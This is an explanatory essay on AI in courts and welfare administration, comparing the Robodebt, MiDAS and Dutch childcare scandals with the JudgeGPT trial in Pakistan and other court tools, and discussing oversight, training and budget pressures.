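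This is a forecast, and it assumes that people can't learn judgement by examining AI's work. But a trainee who has to find the flaw in 50 AI drafts may learn something that reading 50 cases would not teach. Sales proposes protecting parts of legal training in which people must research, draft and reason without AI, and investing heavily in a smaller group of experts who can supervise AI. He also thinks AI might make first decisions on matters such as welfare, with a human court to review them. This would depend on the skills he expects to decline, so the protected training would have to come first.

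### Three welfare scandals

In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, government agencies trying to save money or catch fraud weakened the checks that protect claimants, and claimants were harmed.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was supposed to recover more than A$1 billion in overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their yearly income in tax records, which it spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and therefore owed money. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies with employers. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years before. The agency went from about 20,000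 reviews a year to about 20,000 letters a week. The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to cut costs and catch fraud, and shed about a third of its staff. When a claimant's account differed from an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account the person no longer used. Until August 2015, it could then find fraud without any employee looking at the case, and the penalty was four times the disputed sum. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total,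 about 44,000 accusations were false. The state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority stepped up its pursuit of childcare benefit fraud after a scandal over foreign gangs in 2013. According to Amnesty International, the authority expected the recovered money to cover the cost of the work, which gave it a reason to recover as much as possible. It chose which parents to investigate partly by using a risk model that included nationality, and staff who received a high-risk file had no explanation for the score. No safeguard kept repayments in proportion to the mistake, so a parent who lacked a signature or had not paid a small part of the childcare bill could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the number later rose. In December 2020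 a parliamentary committee found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

Rising caseloads only partly explain these cases. Dutch officials and judges looked at many of the files, but they applied the law so strictly that this made little difference. An Australian officer who carefully averaged a woman's income would have reached the same false debt as the software. Michigan's findings were wrong less often when staff took part, but nearly half of those accusations were still false. The three governments removed the duty to ask whether the result made sense for the person concerned, and having a person sign off on each decision would not have restored it.

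### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The best evidence against the mechanism comes from Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*. Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million pending cases. The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, and cites the passages it finds. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups:

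| Group | Judges | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and a course on using it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

The course on JudgeGPT consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures and practical assignments, with repeated warnings to check the sources. Judges who had access to the tool but did not get the course used it little, and they were not significantly more likely than the control group to describe themselves as frequent users of AI. The researchers could not estimate whether access alone helped judges resolve more cases.

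Pakistan counts resolved cases by district, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course in spring 2024. They estimated that if every judge in a district took it, the district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year. In the median district, about 20% of judges had taken the course, which implies about 1,848 more cases ($0.2 \times 9{,}239$), or 6.3% of the average of 29,201. Appeals did not rise, and the rated quality of written opinions improved slightly.

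The estimate is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges raised their district's total by 6.3%, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, with a tool they opened once or twice a week. The researchers randomly chose which volunteers got the tool first, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, but the number of volunteers in each district wasn't random. A district with many keen judges might have sped up anyway. The researchers found no sign that such districts differed beforehand, and the estimate held up in several other tests, so an increase of some size is likely.

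The trained judges did not report longer hours, so they spent less time on each case. Before the trial, the average judge decided 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on research and writing, or about 37 minutes a case. Deciding a third more cases in the same hours would leave about 28 minutes for each. The mechanism predicts this rise in caseload and fall in time per case, but the court records contain no sign of the damage it also predicts.

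The chat logs may explain why. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. About a fifth asked for help with something the judge had already decided, such as rewording an order. Training shifted judges towards summaries and better wording and away from open-ended legal questions, where the tool is more likely to invent an answer. The remaining fifth of prompts are more worrying because judges used them to hand over part of the judging, for example by asking what the right decision was or having the tool supply the reasoning.

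### What appeals and rated quality reveal

Parties appealed about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases. The rate fell by less than 1% at median exposure, but the fall isn't statistically significant under the strictest tests. The evidence that the rate didn't rise is stronger. Mehmood and colleagues can't yet tell whether higher courts will reverse more of the decisions, because those appeals take years.

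A steady appeal rate is good evidence that quality has not collapsed, at least where both sides have lawyers, but it is weaker evidence about judgement. Suppose haste leads to 20 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. If one in ten of the people wronged appeals, the appeal rate rises from 19 to 21 per 1,000, but if they are all too poor to appeal, it stays at 19. A well-written opinion might also discourage appeals by making a wrong decision look impossible to challenge.

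To rate quality, the researchers had the language model GPT-5-mini compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the experiment began. It rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course, and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers, who didn't know which opinions were which, together agreed with the model's choices 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The quality result covers only 259 judges who had submitted opinions through their courses, and it could be due to chance.

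The ratings also cover only what the judge wrote. If a tenant's lawyer mentioned a hospital stay and the judge forgot it, the opinion may still read well, and neither the model nor the lawyers would detect the omission. Nine months of court records is also too short a period to test Lord Sales's prediction about skills, especially since the judges averaged 11 years' experience before they saw the tool.

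A smaller American experiment measured accuracy more directly. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the other side, but it must first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant that recommends an answer on each requirement and quotes the court filings that support it. Reviewers who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. On some requirements that involve a lot of searching, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. A tool whose output is easy to check can therefore improve both speed and accuracy. However, the requirements were fixed in advance, so reviewers mostly had to find facts rather than weigh reasons.

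### Frauke and the standard dispute

Handling some disputes faster may displace little judgement because they require so little. Frankfurt's local court, which has a major airport in its area, receives more than 10,000 compensation claims a year from air passengers. With IBM, it developed a prototype called Frauke, which picks out details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the parties' documents and suggests passages from the court's earlier judgments. The judge decides the case and chooses which passages to use.

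When the court tested Frauke, European law set compensation for arriving at least three hours late at €250, €400 or €600, depending mainly on the flight's distance. The legislature had already decided most of what a judge would otherwise have to weigh, so judges did not have to assess how much each passenger had suffered. Reading a claim slowly would rarely have given them a reason to decide it differently from the one before.

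The exception is an airline's defence that extraordinary circumstances caused the delay and that it could not reasonably have avoided them. A storm may qualify, but someone has to decide whether the airline should have had a spare crew ready. Ready-made passages could tempt a judge to treat such a case as a standard claim. The risk is greater with the benefits office's late review forms, because "good cause" is the main question in every disputed case and a wrong decision can cost someone their money for food rather than compensation for a delayed flight.

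### Conditions that separate good outcomes from bad

The result of leaving the software unchecked seems to matter a great deal. In Michigan and Australia, a wrong result became a debt unless the claimant managed to stop it. In Pakistan, JudgeGPT's answer had no effect until a judge used it. An agency can choose the safer arrangement even for automated work. The US Social Security Administration uses a model to find disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly. If the model misses such a claim, the claimant waits longer but still gets an ordinary decision.

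Training and checkable sources also appear to help. JudgeGPT and the default judgment assistant both let users open the passage behind an answer, whereas Dutch staff received only a high-risk file with no explanation. The Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT much more after training, so an office that buys software but cuts spending on training may get few of the benefits that justified the purchase. Its staff may also be less able to recognise a bad answer.

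The three scandals differ from the court trials in many other ways, including the law, the technology and the wealth of the people affected, so the comparison cannot prove that these conditions made the difference. But the role of money is hard to dismiss. The government budgeted for Robodebt's savings before anyone had measured how often its debts were wrong, so admitting errors meant finding the money elsewhere. JudgeGPT came with no savings target or higher quota. That could change, because Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the tool saves about $38.50 for every dollar spent. Their estimate values the extra cases at the salaries of the additional judges who would have been needed to decide them without the tool. A government could collect that saving only by appointing fewer judges, and the remaining judges would have to keep up the faster pace.
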